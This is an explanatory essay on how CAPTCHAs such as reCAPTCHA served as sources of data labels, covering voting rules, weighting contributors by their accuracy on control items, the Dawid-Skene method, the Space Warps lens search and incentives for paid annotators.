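Voting does not correct a mistake that most people make. Older books often use the long s (ſ), which looks like an f without its full crossbar. The blog post *an unexpected risk of using re captcha* (2013) shows a real challenge containing "goatſucker", an old name for the nightjar that most modern readers would take for an obscenity. If two visitors and one OCR program all read the letter as f, the wrong reading would become the label.

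If neither program had read the word that way, a third visitor with the same misreading would turn it into a control word with the misreading as its answer. People who knew the long s would then fail the challenge. Demoting control words that visitors often failed would not help, because most visitors would misread this one the same way and pass.

An error survives double typing only if both typists make it or if someone resolves a difference between them incorrectly. In the German texts that Haaf and colleagues checked, the surviving errors often involved the same few pairs of similar letters: f and long s, u and n, b and h, r and t. The error rate for books from 1780 to 1799 was nearly 12 times that for books from 1840 to 1859. English printers had largely abandoned the long s by the early 1800s, so the newspaper test, whose oldest articles date from 1860, could not have detected confusion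 between f and long s. Its 99.1% accuracy may be too high an estimate for older books.

Programs and people can also make the same mistake. If one program and two hurried visitors all read "modern" as "modem", then "modem" reaches the required 2.5 votes. The same narrow gap between the r and the n misled all three, so the program's half vote is not the independent support it appears to be.

In Snapshot Serengeti, a single volunteer was right about 85% of the time. Accuracy rose to about 90% with five volunteers and 95% with ten, and approached 98% after twenty. The combined answers were slightly more accurate than those of individual experts (97.9% against 96.6%). But accuracy varied greatly between species. The label was always right for giraffes, while only half of the photographs labelled as aardwolves contained one. For very rare animals such as civets and striped hyenas, accuracy stayed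 low even with 30 volunteers. People tended to confuse these animals with others of similar size, shape and colour, and extra votes don't help when the voters make the same mistake.

Harvey and colleagues use a distinction from measurement theory. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result is correct. Agreement between labellers is evidence of reliability. Labelling teams often treat it as evidence of validity too, partly because they can calculate it without knowing any correct answers. Most of the managers interviewed knew, however, that reliable labels can still be wrong.

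Having someone review the accepted labels may not catch the wrong ones either. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an annotator checked labels in image benchmarks, including those of 30 images for which the researchers knew the truth. The annotator never called a correct label wrong but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. The percentage means little because it comes from one person and a handful of mistakes, but all the errors were of the kind one would expect from someone who has been shown a plausible answer. reCAPTCHA avoided this problem by having visitors type what they read without seeing the OCR programs' guesses or each other's.

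The accuracy test could miss mistakes that the professional transcribers and the visitors shared. The team inspected the professional transcripts only where reCAPTCHA's text differed from them. If both groups had misread a smudged "b" as "h", the texts would have matched and the word would have counted as correct.

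## What became of CAPTCHAs as a source of labels

reCAPTCHA's design does not depend on words. Any item that people can identify and programs cannot could take the place of the unknown word, as long as the system also has similar items with known answers. Photographs were the obvious next step, because in the 2000s software was still poor at working out what they showed.

### From words to images

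*TagCaptcha* (Morrison, Marchand-Maillet and Bruno, 2010) copied the control-word design almost exactly. Visitors saw three photographs and typed one English word to describe each. The system already had tags for two of them. If the visitor's words for those two were acceptable, the visitor passed and the system kept the third word as a candidate tag. Once two people had given similar tags for a photograph, it joined the set of tagged photographs and could serve as a control. That set began as a random tenth of a collection of 8,647 stock photographs that came with keywords.

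Unlike a printed word, a photograph can have several reasonable labels, such as "wolf", "dog" and "animal" for the same picture. TagCaptcha therefore accepted near matches, using a score for how close two words are in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. "Wolf" and "dog" scored 0.93 out of 1, and the demonstration version accepted anything from 0.50 upwards. At that setting, a random guess passed for a given photograph 9.5% of the time, so a guessing program would pass both controls about 0.9% of the time, which is 90 times the conventional limit of one in 10,000. A stricter setting of 0.76 would have met the limit but failed more people.

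People already failed often. Twelve volunteers from the researchers' laboratory took 20 tests each and passed 70% of them. Some did not know the English word, and one knowingly misspelled "stalactite". Guessers passed 0.9% of the tests, so the likelihood ratio of a pass was about 78, compared with 95,000 for a control word.

Accepting near matches also let errors into the labels. A photograph of a bear was labelled "otter", presumably because someone had earlier tagged it "animal", which is close in meaning to both. reCAPTCHA accepted a wrong reading only if several readers made the same mistake, whereas TagCaptcha's matching rule could count two different answers as agreement.

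House numbers avoid this problem because each has a single correct reading. Google began adding photographs of them from Street View, its collection of street-level images, to reCAPTCHA in about 2012, according to SlashGear's *Street View And reCAPTCHA Teams Create Puzzle-Solving Algorithm*. Google explained that visitors' readings made Google Maps "more precise and complete", in a text that survives in a copy titled *Creation of Value*.

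Google introduced version 2 of reCAPTCHA in December 2014. *Are you a robot?* (Shet, 2014) describes a checkbox that is enough for most visitors. If the software can't tell whether a visitor is human, it can show pictures and ask the visitor to select all those that match a clue, such as cats or turkeys. Later grids contain either nine separate photographs or one photograph cut into 16 squares. Clicking on pictures removes the problem of synonyms, but some ambiguity remains. *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) suggests that when the clue is "motorcycles", the service may also accept squares that show only the rider.

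Google was open about wanting the answers but vague about what it did with them. Its explanation listed "digitizing text, annotating images, and building machine learning datasets", and one of its slogans was "Stop a bot. Build a bot." *Image based CAPTCHA challenges*, a US patent (Liu, 2017), describes how a system could show many users an image with an unknown characteristic, infer the characteristic from their answers, and then train models. The *Science* paper reported a voting rule and an accuracy test for words, but Google does not seem to have published either for the image grids, so outsiders cannot tell how good the labels were.

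Many people believe that reCAPTCHA's image grids trained driverless cars. TechRadar's *Captcha if you can* told readers that they were helping to pilot one by identifying street signs. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) say only that people suspect this because so many challenges involve traffic. Of 1,000 challenges that Sivakorn and Gottlieb collected, 76% asked for bicycles, buses, crosswalks, motorcycles or cars. That share is consistent with the suspicion, but it would also be consistent with Google just using photographs taken from the road. Google and the driverless-car maker Waymo are both subsidiaries of Alphabet, but Google's published explanation mentioned maps and machine-learning datasets, not cars.

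hCaptcha, a competitor run by the company Intuition Machines, made labelling an explicit business. Companies that needed labelled images paid for them, visitors to websites did the labelling, and the websites received a share of the money. Plesner and colleagues mention these rewards for website owners as one of hCaptcha's selling points. The labels did not always cover the cost of the security service, however. When the internet company Cloudflare moved to hCaptcha in 2020, it agreed to pay hCaptcha instead of being a paid partner.

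### How labels undermine the test

A labelling CAPTCHA is useful only for items that programs cannot label, but the labels are mainly used to train programs to label such items. If the training succeeds, bots can pass the test, and the labels lose most of their value because a program can produce them more cheaply. Morrison and colleagues saw this outcome as a benefit, since a program that solved TagCaptcha would be an advance in image search, but a website under attack by bots would need another test.

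House numbers went through this change within about two years. In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013) trained a network on Google's internal collection of tens of millions of transcribed numbers. On the 89% of images where its confidence was highest, the network was 98% accurate, about as good as human operators. Google used the system to transcribe close to 100 million house numbers. A similar network read the hardest reCAPTCHA text with 99.8% accuracy. Google cited that result a year later when it said that distorted text was no longer a dependable test.

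The paper does not show that visitors had trained the program that replaced them. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that operators had typed in the house numbers for an existing Google project, and they thank a team in India for the labelling. The CAPTCHA text was synthetic, so Google presumably already had the answers. Visitors' readings may have improved Google Maps without contributing to this result.

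Google responded by asking fewer people to solve puzzles. In the week before the launch of version 2, according to Shet, more than 60% of WordPress's reCAPTCHA traffic and more than 80% of that at Humble Bundle, a games shop, went through without a puzzle and so supplied no labels. Version 3, released in 2018, gives each visitor a risk score based on their behaviour and shows no challenge of its own, so it collects no labels either.

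The image grids did not stay difficult for long either. In *I Am Robot* (2016), Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis solved 70.78% of them automatically, taking about 19 seconds each, with the help of existing image-recognition services, including Google's own reverse image search. Plesner and colleagues solved 100% in 2024 and found no significant difference between the number of challenges that people and their bot had to solve. In one of their tests, the bot had to solve a median of 13 challenges before the service let it through.

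None of these attackers needed the answers Google had collected. Plesner and colleagues used about 14,000 labelled images, most from a public dataset. Keeping visitors' labels secret would not have protected the test, because any large enough collection of labelled photographs could train a program to pass it.

By 2025, general-purpose AI models could solve many CAPTCHAs without special training. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) cites Halligan, a 2025 system built on GPT-4o, which solved 60.7% of challenges across 26 types and 68.0% of those from reCAPTCHA v2. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 56.8% of a varied set, while extra training raised an open model's score from 39.3% to 84.2%. In *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), the best of eight agents scored 90% across ten types of challenge, and four made no mistakes in transcribing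 text.

In September 2026, Sivakorn and Gottlieb passed 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions using free models on an ordinary laptop. Half of the successful sessions took less than a minute. They also gave Claude Sonnet 5 written instructions and no code, and it chose exactly the right pictures in 95.5% of the nine-picture grids and 50.5% of the 16-square grids. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik found in *Dazed & Confused* (2023) that university students got 93% of image challenges right. These figures do not measure quite the same thing, but they are close enough that passing is only weak evidence that a visitor is human. Labels collected from visitors who pass would now be a mixture of human and machine answers.

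Programs can also label data for one another. Salman and Bicakci paired a small, fast image classifier with a larger, slower AI model. When the classifier is unsure, the larger model answers, and its answers become training labels for the classifier. The classifier typically learns a new kind of object after one or two encounters, with no human involved. reCAPTCHA originally worked in much the same way, but with people supplying the answers.

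Researchers are still looking for tests that only people can pass. Song and colleagues also checked whether the solver's clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle properly. With this check, the best agent succeeded only 45% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88% to 24% on the same types of task. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduced 27 new types of puzzle that test skills such as tracking changes over time and dragging objects precisely. People solved nearly all of them, while leading agents solved fewer than 10%. Both teams tested models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

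Even if these tests last, they will not bring back free labelling. A record of mouse movements does not label a photograph or a word. In most of the new puzzles, a program generates the answer along with the puzzle, as in an ordinary CAPTCHA, so there is no unknown item for the visitor to identify.

### What users gave and what they got

Searles and colleagues recorded how long more than 3,600 people at the University of California, Irvine, took to get past reCAPTCHA v2 when they opened an account or recovered a password. The checkbox took 1.85 seconds on average and the image challenge 10.4 seconds. The researchers then estimated the total time that people worldwide had spent on reCAPTCHA:

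| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period assumed | 5 years | 9 years |
| Sessions, at 100 million a day | 183 billion | 329 billion |
| Average time per session | 9.8 seconds | 3.53 seconds |
| Total time | 497 million hours | 322 million hours |
| Value at $7.50 an hour | $3.7 billion | $2.4 billion |

The total is 819 million hours, or $6.1 billion in unpaid wages. The researchers calculated it by holding a 2010 usage figure constant for 14 years. They consider that figure conservative, and Sivakorn and colleagues cite reports of more than 200 million challenges a day by 2016.

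Their estimates of what Google gained are much less convincing. The researchers value the full set of labels at $8.75 billion to $32.3 billion per sale, assuming that each of 250 billion challenges produced a label worth selling. But version 1 needed about 2.7 challenges to decipher one word, and the prices come from what Google charged customers to label their data, which is not evidence that it sold visitors' answers. They also value tracking cookies at $888 billion by counting a new $2.70 cookie for every session, although a browser can keep the same cookie through many sessions.

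Searles and colleagues conclude that reCAPTCHA version 2 exists to collect free labels and tracking data while "masquerading as a security service". They point out that researchers beat the leading image CAPTCHAs in 2010, four years before Google adopted image challenges. This is a good reason to doubt the security of these challenges, but it does not establish Google's motive. A test that researchers can beat may still stop simpler bots, and many websites wanted such a test.

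The critics have a stronger argument about consent. Someone who needs to reset a password cannot refuse the challenge without giving up on the reset. Google also ran Image Labeler, a service where people volunteered to do similar work. Google told these volunteers that their answers helped to verify labels on images used to train its models, and that it shared some of the results publicly.

Defenders reply that Google never hid what it was doing. A contributor to the question-and-answer site Skeptics Stack Exchange (2016) points out that the original reCAPTCHA box displayed an explanation that the words came from scanned books and that typing them helped to digitize old texts. At first, the labelling also added little or no time for visitors who would have had to solve a CAPTCHA anyway, since a reCAPTCHA took no longer than a conventional one in the *Science* paper's user test. This defence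 works only while the test provides security. If bots pass the image grids about as often as people do, the ten seconds a visitor spends on one give the website very little protection.

The dispute reached court in *Rojas-Lozano v. Google*. Gabriela Rojas-Lozano had typed two words to open a Gmail account, and in 2015 she sued on behalf of herself and other users, arguing that Google had profited from their transcriptions without telling or paying them. A federal magistrate judge in California dismissed the case in February 2016. The judge reasoned that the second word took only seconds to type, that users received a free email account, and that Rojas-Lozano had not plausibly shown that people would have refused if they had known about the transcription. The ruling concerned consumer protection and unjust enrichment, and did not settle whether companies should collect labels this way.

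A more recent change in Google's legal role may limit the practice. Under European data protection law, a data controller decides why and how to process personal data, while a data processor handles the data on a controller's instructions. Google had treated itself as a controller of reCAPTCHA data. In January 2026, Sheik (2026) announced in *Switching Google's role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor* that from 2 April Google would be a processor and the websites that use reCAPTCHA would be controllers. Some customers doubted that this gave them any real control. One asked how a website could instruct Google under a contract that Google had written and customers could not change.

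According to Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Google may now use customer data only to provide and maintain reCAPTCHA and to keep its security effective. The service's terms already included this limit. The announcement and the FAQ do not mention answers to image challenges. If those answers count as customer data, Google can no longer use them to improve its maps or train unrelated models, uses it once advertised.

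## Weighting contributors by their record on known items

reCAPTCHA judged its visitors one challenge at a time and kept no running score. A paid worker or a keen volunteer may answer hundreds of items for the same project, so a project that mixes control items into the work can build up a record for each person. It can then count a good contributor's answers for more than a mediocre one's, instead of giving one vote to everybody who gets past a gate.

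### From a score to a weight

The record begins as a fraction. A contributor who gets c of n control items right has an estimated accuracy of c/n.

To see what an answer from someone with accuracy p is worth, take a question with two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely beforehand. This person says "A" with probability p if A is true and with probability 1 − p if B is true, so hearing "A" multiplies the odds on A by p/(1 − p). If contributors make their mistakes independently, the multipliers from several people can simply be multiplied together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives each vote a weight of

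w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The answer with the larger total weight is more likely to be correct. In *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Berend and Kontorovich credit Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors if the contributors' accuracies are known and their mistakes are independent.

Under this rule, one contributor with 95% accuracy (weight 2.94) outvotes three with 70% accuracy who all give the opposite answer (0.85 each, 2.54 in total). The odds that the better contributor is right are only about 3 to 2, and a fourth opponent with 70% accuracy would reverse the result. Someone who guesses at random has a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 30% of the time has a negative weight, because their answer is evidence for the other option.

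With K options, some assumption about the wrong answers is necessary. The simplest is that a contributor who errs is equally likely to pick any of the K − 1 wrong options. Each wrong answer then has probability (1 − p)/(K − 1), and the weight becomes

w = ln(p(K − 1) / (1 − p)).

| Accuracy | 2 options | 4 options | 100 options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | −0.62 | 0.48 | 3.98 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.10 | 4.60 |
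| 70% | 0.85 | 1.95 | 5.44 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 4.04 | 7.54 |

The weight is zero when p = 1/K, the accuracy of a random guess among K options. An accuracy of 35% is worse than guessing when there are two options but far better when there are 100.

The formula gives infinite weight to anyone with a perfect score. Someone who gets three out of three control items right has an estimated accuracy of 100%, so their answer overrules everyone else's. A common fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each record. Three out of three then becomes four out of five, which gives a weight of 1.39 on a question with two options, and ten out of ten becomes eleven out of twelve, which gives a weight of 2.40.

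In *Cheaper and Better*, Li and Liu (2015) prefer a straight-line version, p − 1/K, which never becomes infinite. The contributor with 95% accuracy now counts 0.45, and the three with 70% accuracy count 0.20 each, so together they outweigh the more accurate contributor by 0.60 to 0.45. Berend and Kontorovich point out that the straight-line rule cannot take proper advantage of a single excellent contributor.

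Short records are unreliable even when nobody has a perfect score. A contributor who gets eight out of ten items right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 49% to 94%. That uncertainty can justify leaving some contributors out. In a simulation with 31 workers and ten control items each, Li and Liu got better labels by using fewer than ten top-ranked workers than by using as many of them as the budget allowed.

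*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), by contrast, found that when AI models act as judges, it is usually better to use a limited set of known labels to calibrate every judge than to pick out the most accurate ones. The two results are compatible. A weak contributor with the correct weight does no harm, so the reason to drop people is that their weights aren't known well enough. Weights are easier to estimate for AI judges because a developer can run every judge on all the known items it has, whereas a worker who stays for half an hour may see only ten.

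### Checking reCAPTCHA's half vote

The same formula offers a check on the decision to give each OCR program half a vote. The check is rough, because it needs a value for K and nobody knows how many plausible readings a blurred word has. Suppose there are 100. People read 95% of words correctly, and the OCR program in the accuracy test read about 35% of the suspicious ones. The weights are

person: ln(0.95 × 99 / 0.05) ≈ 7.5

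program: ln(0.35 × 99 / 0.65) ≈ 4.0

which makes a program's reading worth about 0.53 of a person's.

The voting rule explains why the exact weights made little difference, as the designers reported in the *Science* paper. With a threshold of 2.5, any program weight from 0.5 to just under 0.75 leads to the same decisions, because two people and one program always reach the threshold, while one person and two programs fall short. For the accuracies above, the ideal weight stays within that range for any K between about 70 and 80,000. It is also within the range, at 0.68, if K is 100 and people read only 78% of unknown words correctly, as the Mechanical Turk experiment suggested.

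The formula does much worse at predicting how often the accepted readings are wrong. These weights imply that a reading backed by two visitors and one program is wrong about once in a million words. The estimate for suspicious words was closer to one in 36, or one in 70 if segmentation caused half of the errors. People and programs tend to make the same mistakes, such as reading "modern" as "modem", whereas the formula assumes that misreadings are spread evenly over 99 alternatives. Log-odds weights are a reasonable guide to how much one contributor should count relative to another, but the confidence they imply can be far too high.

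### Typed answers and two-option answers

A control word was an unusually efficient test because the visitor had to type the answer. A pass multiplied the odds that the visitor was a careful reader rather than a guesser by 95,000. On a two-option control item, a careful reader is right 95% of the time and a guesser half the time, so a correct answer multiplies those odds by only 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Matching one control word therefore takes 18 correct answers on two-option items (1.9¹⁷ is about 55,000 and 1.9¹⁸ about 104,000), or nine on four-option items.

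A careful contributor would answer 18 two-option items in a row correctly only 40% of the time. Each mistake divides the odds by ten, which cancels the effect of between three and four correct answers. A careful contributor would therefore need about 23 items on average to provide the same evidence as 18 correct answers in a row.

Many labelling tasks offer only a few options, and a project can't easily avoid the problem by using typed answers only for its control items. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends that control items have the same format and come from the same distribution as the rest of the work. Otherwise contributors could recognise them, and a good score on them might not carry over to the real items.

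CrowdFlower, a crowd-work platform later renamed Figure Eight and now part of the data company Appen, both screened contributors and weighted their answers. Appen's *Test Question Enabling and Quiz Mode* describes an entry quiz consisting only of control items, which by default is as long as one page of work. Contributors who fail get no pay and can never work on that job. Those who pass see one control item on each later page of up to 19 items. Appen's *Guide To Test Question Settings Quality Control* explains that anyone who drops below the customer's minimum accuracy is removed from the job and has all their answers discarded.

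Customers set the minimum themselves. It was 70% in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), a study that recruited its participants through CrowdFlower. On a quiz of ten two-option items, a guesser reaches 70% by luck 17% of the time:

(120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.17.

The numerator counts the ways to get seven, eight, nine or ten right. With four options per item, about one guesser in 285 would pass. Raising the minimum to 90% cuts the share of guessers who pass with two options to 1%, but it rejects nearly 9% of contributors whose true accuracy is 95%.

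Control items on later pages screen out many of the guessers who pass the quiz. If the quiz counts towards the running score, a guesser who passes with seven out of ten has an even chance of removal after the next page, because one wrong answer lowers the score to seven out of eleven, which is below 70%.

According to *Guidelines to Figure-Eight (CrowdFlower) Platform* (2021), CrowdFlower collected three answers per item by default and weighted each by the contributor's "trust", their accuracy on the control items. These weights vary much less than log-odds weights. Among people who have passed a 70% gate, trust ranges only from 0.7 to 1, so two contributors at 70% outvote one at 95%. With log-odds weights, the contributor at 95% would win on a two-option task (2.94 against 1.69). CrowdFlower's weights could therefore change few decisions, and its quality control depended mostly on the gate.

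### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Some projects have no control items, or too few. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene faced this problem with medical records, where several observers may record different answers about the same patient and nobody knows the true one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway, by using the observers' agreement with one another. The method goes round in a loop:

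1. Guess the labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as correct and estimate each contributor's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to work out the probability of each label again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each answer the same 100 two-option questions. Ann and Ben agree on 90 of them. Cal gives the same answer as they do on 45 of those 90, and sides with each of them on five of the other ten. In the first round, Cal's vote decides the ten questions on which Ann and Ben differ. Measured against the majority, Ann and Ben each score 95% and Cal scores 55%. Those scores give Cal a weight of only 0.20, so his vote no longer settles the ten disputed labels, and the two options become almost equally likely. In the next round, Cal's estimated accuracy falls to just over 50%, and his answers have almost no effect from then on.

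The full method keeps more than one number per person. For every true label it estimates how often the contributor gives each possible answer, and it stores these rates in a table called a confusion matrix. If a fraction π(k) of all items have the true label k, and two contributors answer a and b, then

P(true label is k) ∝ π(k) × P(first contributor says a, if k is true) × P(second says b, if k is true).

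The confusion matrix separates bias from noise. Ipeirotis (2011) gives the example of a real worker who sorted websites by content, from G for harmless sites to X for adult ones. The worker marked 99.9% of the G sites as G, but also marked 99.2% of the X sites as G. If nine sites in ten were G, this worker would be right 90% of the time, and a single accuracy score would give them a high weight. The confusion matrix shows that their "G" carries almost no information, because they are about equally likely to give it for both kinds of site. Their rare "X" is more informative, since they gave that answer 16 times as often for X sites as for G sites. A contributor who consistently mixes up two categories is also useful, because the system can correct for a known habit.

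*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared methods on simulated contributors. Dawid-Skene recovered six to seven percentage points more labels than majority voting. The lead grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when contributors missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms, as expected, since Dawid-Skene tracks the two kinds of error separately. Dawid-Skene also beat a rule that gave each contributor a single weight, by 3.9 to 7.0 points. This is weaker evidence against single weights in general, because the rule capped the reward for agreement, and typical experts and typical mediocre contributors both reached the cap.

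Dawid-Skene depends on contributors making their mistakes independently. The 100 sets of answers would look the same if Ann and Ben were making identical guesses and Cal were right every time. In that case, the loop would still trust Ann and Ben, because it starts from the majority answer. Ten control items would probably reveal the error, since Cal would get all ten right and Ann about five.

AI contributors are especially likely to break the assumption. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that language models share training data and design, so their errors are not independent even when nobody has coordinated them. Known answers help here too. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had two language models classify code comments, and used 400 human-labelled examples to set the starting values for the models' confusion matrices.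 When there are only two contributors and they disagree, there is no majority to start from, so the loop needs outside information about which one to believe.

### How many control items to use

Every control item takes the place of an item that the project needs labeled. reCAPTCHA used half of its visitors' answers for control words. It could do this because the visitors were unpaid and had to prove they were human anyway.

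Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for numerical estimates such as prices. In their simplest model, each contributor has a fixed bias (always guessing too low, for instance) plus random error. The project measures the bias on k control items and subtracts it from the contributor's other answers. If each contributor answers ℓ items in total, the average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

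(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k).

More control items shrink the top of this fraction, because they measure the bias more precisely, but they also shrink the bottom, because fewer answers remain for the real items. The best k is close to √ℓ. For a contributor who answers 100 items, the formula gives:

| Control items | Real items | Squared error compared with the best choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99 | 65% higher |
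| 5 | 95 | 3% higher |
| 9 | 91 | Lowest |
| 20 | 80 | 7% higher |
| 50 | 50 | 67% higher |

A project that uses five to 20 known items loses little. If contributors also differ in how erratic they are, the rule becomes √(3ℓ), or about 17 known items in 100.

The square-root rule applies when a project scores people on control items alone. If it estimates accuracy and answers together, as Dawid and Skene did, the best number of control items falls to about ℓ/√N, where N is the number of real items. A contributor who answers 100 out of 10,000 items would then need only one control item. But this reduction depends on modelling people's errors correctly. When Liu and colleagues simulated biased contributors and analysed the answers with a model that assumed no bias, the joint method needed almost half of all items to be controls, and it still did worse than scoring on control items alone.

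Real contributors can easily be biased in the same direction. The researchers asked 155 students to estimate the prices of 80 household products, and every one of them tended to guess too low. Comparing the students' guesses with one another could not have revealed this. In a second data set, 386 people predicted the margins of American football games and showed no common bias, though some were more erratic than others. The predicted number of control items matched the football data well but was somewhat too low for the prices.

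Liu and colleagues proved the rule only for numerical estimates and for contributors who all do the same amount of work. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, one reviewer objected that most crowd workers do only a few tasks while some do a great many. The researchers replied that they expected the results to extend to unequal workloads, and reported finding the same square-root pattern, multiplied by a constant, in a standard model for tasks with fixed options. Under the rule, someone who answers only four items would get two control items, which are too few to judge reliability well when each question has two options.

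The rule covers how many control items each person sees, but the project may need a much larger pool of them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that when the pool is small, items repeat and workers point them out to one another. For preference judgements, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* suggests a set of a few tens to a hundred.

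The difficulty of the control items matters as well as their number. In *How Many Workers to Ask?*, Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014) analysed 250,000 answers from 3,000 workers on Microsoft's internal labelling platform. The best and worst workers did about equally well on easy items but differed more on hard ones. (The researchers counted the majority answer as correct, which is least safe on hard items.) A set of easy control items would therefore give almost everyone the same weight. reCAPTCHA's control words had this weakness, since three people had already read each of them without trouble.

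A fixed weight for each worker is also not ideal if skill matters mainly on hard items. Abraham and colleagues did better in simulations with a rule that weights workers almost equally at first. As an item gets more conflicting answers, and so looks harder, the rule gives more weight to the workers with the best records.

### Volunteers who search for gravitational lenses

Space Warps, an astronomy project, used this kind of weighting on a large scale to find gravitational lenses. A gravitational lens is a galaxy, or a group of galaxies, whose gravity bends the light of something behind it into arcs or multiple images. Lenses are rare, and software at the time was not reliable enough at finding them to replace human inspection. *Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) reports that about 37,000 volunteers made 11 million classifications of some 430,000 images of the sky over eight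 months.

The project mixed in two kinds of known image: real pictures with a simulated lens added, and pictures that experts had found to contain no lens. Known images made up 40% of what a new volunteer saw. The share fell in steps to 10% after 60 images, and the team kept it above zero so that volunteers would stay alert. Volunteers learned immediately after each known image whether they had been right, which also taught them what a lens looks like. This feedback also reveals which images had known answers, which is a greater risk when contributors have a reason to cheat.

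The software tracked the share of simulated lenses each volunteer had spotted and the share of empty images they had correctly passed over. Both started at 50%, so a newcomer's answers carried no weight. Every image started with a one in 5,000 probability of containing a lens, which volunteers' classifications then raised or lowered.

Suppose a volunteer spots 90% of lenses and raises a false alarm on 5% of empty images. When this volunteer marks a lens, the odds that the image contains one rise by a factor of 0.90/0.05 = 18. If four such volunteers all marked a lens, the probability would rise from one in 5,000 to just over 95%, the level at which the project counted an image as a candidate. The project retired an image when its probability fell below one in ten million. Real volunteers were less consistent, and an image typically needed about ten classifications to reach either limit.

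With this weighting, the project found about 90% of the simulated lenses with very few false alarms. When the researchers reran the analysis with the same weight for everyone, detection never reached 80% in the main search, or 60% in a second round that used harder images. Weighting therefore produced a large gain, although the second round contained only 152 simulated lenses. The team had also chosen simulations that were fairly easy to see, and expected to find a smaller share of real lenses.

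The busiest 1% of volunteers, 375 people, made 90% of the total contribution, measured by the information in their answers. This was mostly because they classified more images than others who were skilled enough. Volunteers who had seen fewer than ten known images held about half of the crowd's total skill, and a strict entry test of ten items would have excluded their answers.

About 60% of the missed lenses seem to have been overlooked because only low-skill or inexperienced volunteers happened to see them. Their classifications carried little weight and moved the estimated probability of a lens up and down almost at random. Marshall and colleagues proposed sending promising images to the volunteers with the best records.

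## Careless contributors, incentives and AI-written answers

### Why a paid worker may not try

The Space Warps volunteers wanted to find gravitational lenses, whereas reCAPTCHA's visitors wanted to get into a website. Trying to read only one word would not have saved those visitors time, and once they were in, they had no reason to pass the test again.

A worker paid five cents per item earns $9 an hour by reading each item carefully for twenty seconds and $36 an hour by glancing at it for five, as long as the employer pays for both. Employers usually pay for both. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) analysed 712,930 submissions on Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid participants. Researchers using the platform approved about 99.7% of the submissions that they either approved or rejected.

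Low effort is only one cause of bad answers, and control items detect some causes better than others:

| Cause | Typical pattern | When hidden control items detect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inattention | Scattered mistakes, often late in a session | When they continue throughout the work |
| Low skill | Mistakes on hard items | When they are as hard as the real items |
| Habitual bias | The same mistake every time | When they include the categories the person confuses |
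| Deliberate minimum effort | Quick answers wherever a check seems unlikely | When the worker can neither recognise them nor get them right cheaply |

One person can fit several rows of the table. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Litman traced bot-like answers to people abroad who knew little or no English and filled in surveys for money. Litman also found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker IDs, so the person now answering may not be the one who earned the account's good record on control items.

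### Feedback during the work

A hidden control item measures carelessness but does little to prevent it. A visible one, usually called visible gold, shows the worker any mistakes immediately after they answer. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* tested this on Mechanical Turk. Workers had to draw a box around every face in photographs containing one to 14 faces, a task that tempts workers to take shortcuts.

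The score for each face was the area shared by the worker's box and the correct box, divided by the total area they covered. A box of the right size shifted sideways by a tenth of its width scores 82%, and a missed face scores zero. Workers with ordinary pay and no feedback averaged 73.7%. As the number of faces in an image grew, they spent less time on each face and did worse, so control images with two or three faces would have overstated their accuracy.

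The researchers compared several remedies:

| Condition | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary pay, no feedback | 73.7% |
| Pay in proportion to the number of faces | 69.1% |
| Small fixed fee, plus a bonus for each correct box | 59.5% |
| Feedback on one image in five, with warnings for poor work | 75.5% |
| Feedback on one image in five, with bonuses for good work | 74.7% |
| Feedback with warnings, bonuses, extra checks and a running score | 79.3% |

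Sharing an image among several workers did not help either. Surprisingly, the bonus for each correct box failed, even though it paid directly for good work. The researchers suspect that workers saw a guaranteed fee of four cents and did not trust the promise of more.

Feedback with warnings improved the score by less than two percentage points, while the final design improved it by 5.6. That design checked workers often at first and less often later, issued another control image after each failure, and blocked anyone who failed three in a row and had a low average. It also displayed the worker's current accuracy and bonus level at the top of the screen. Because the researchers introduced these changes together, the experiment does not show which mattered most.

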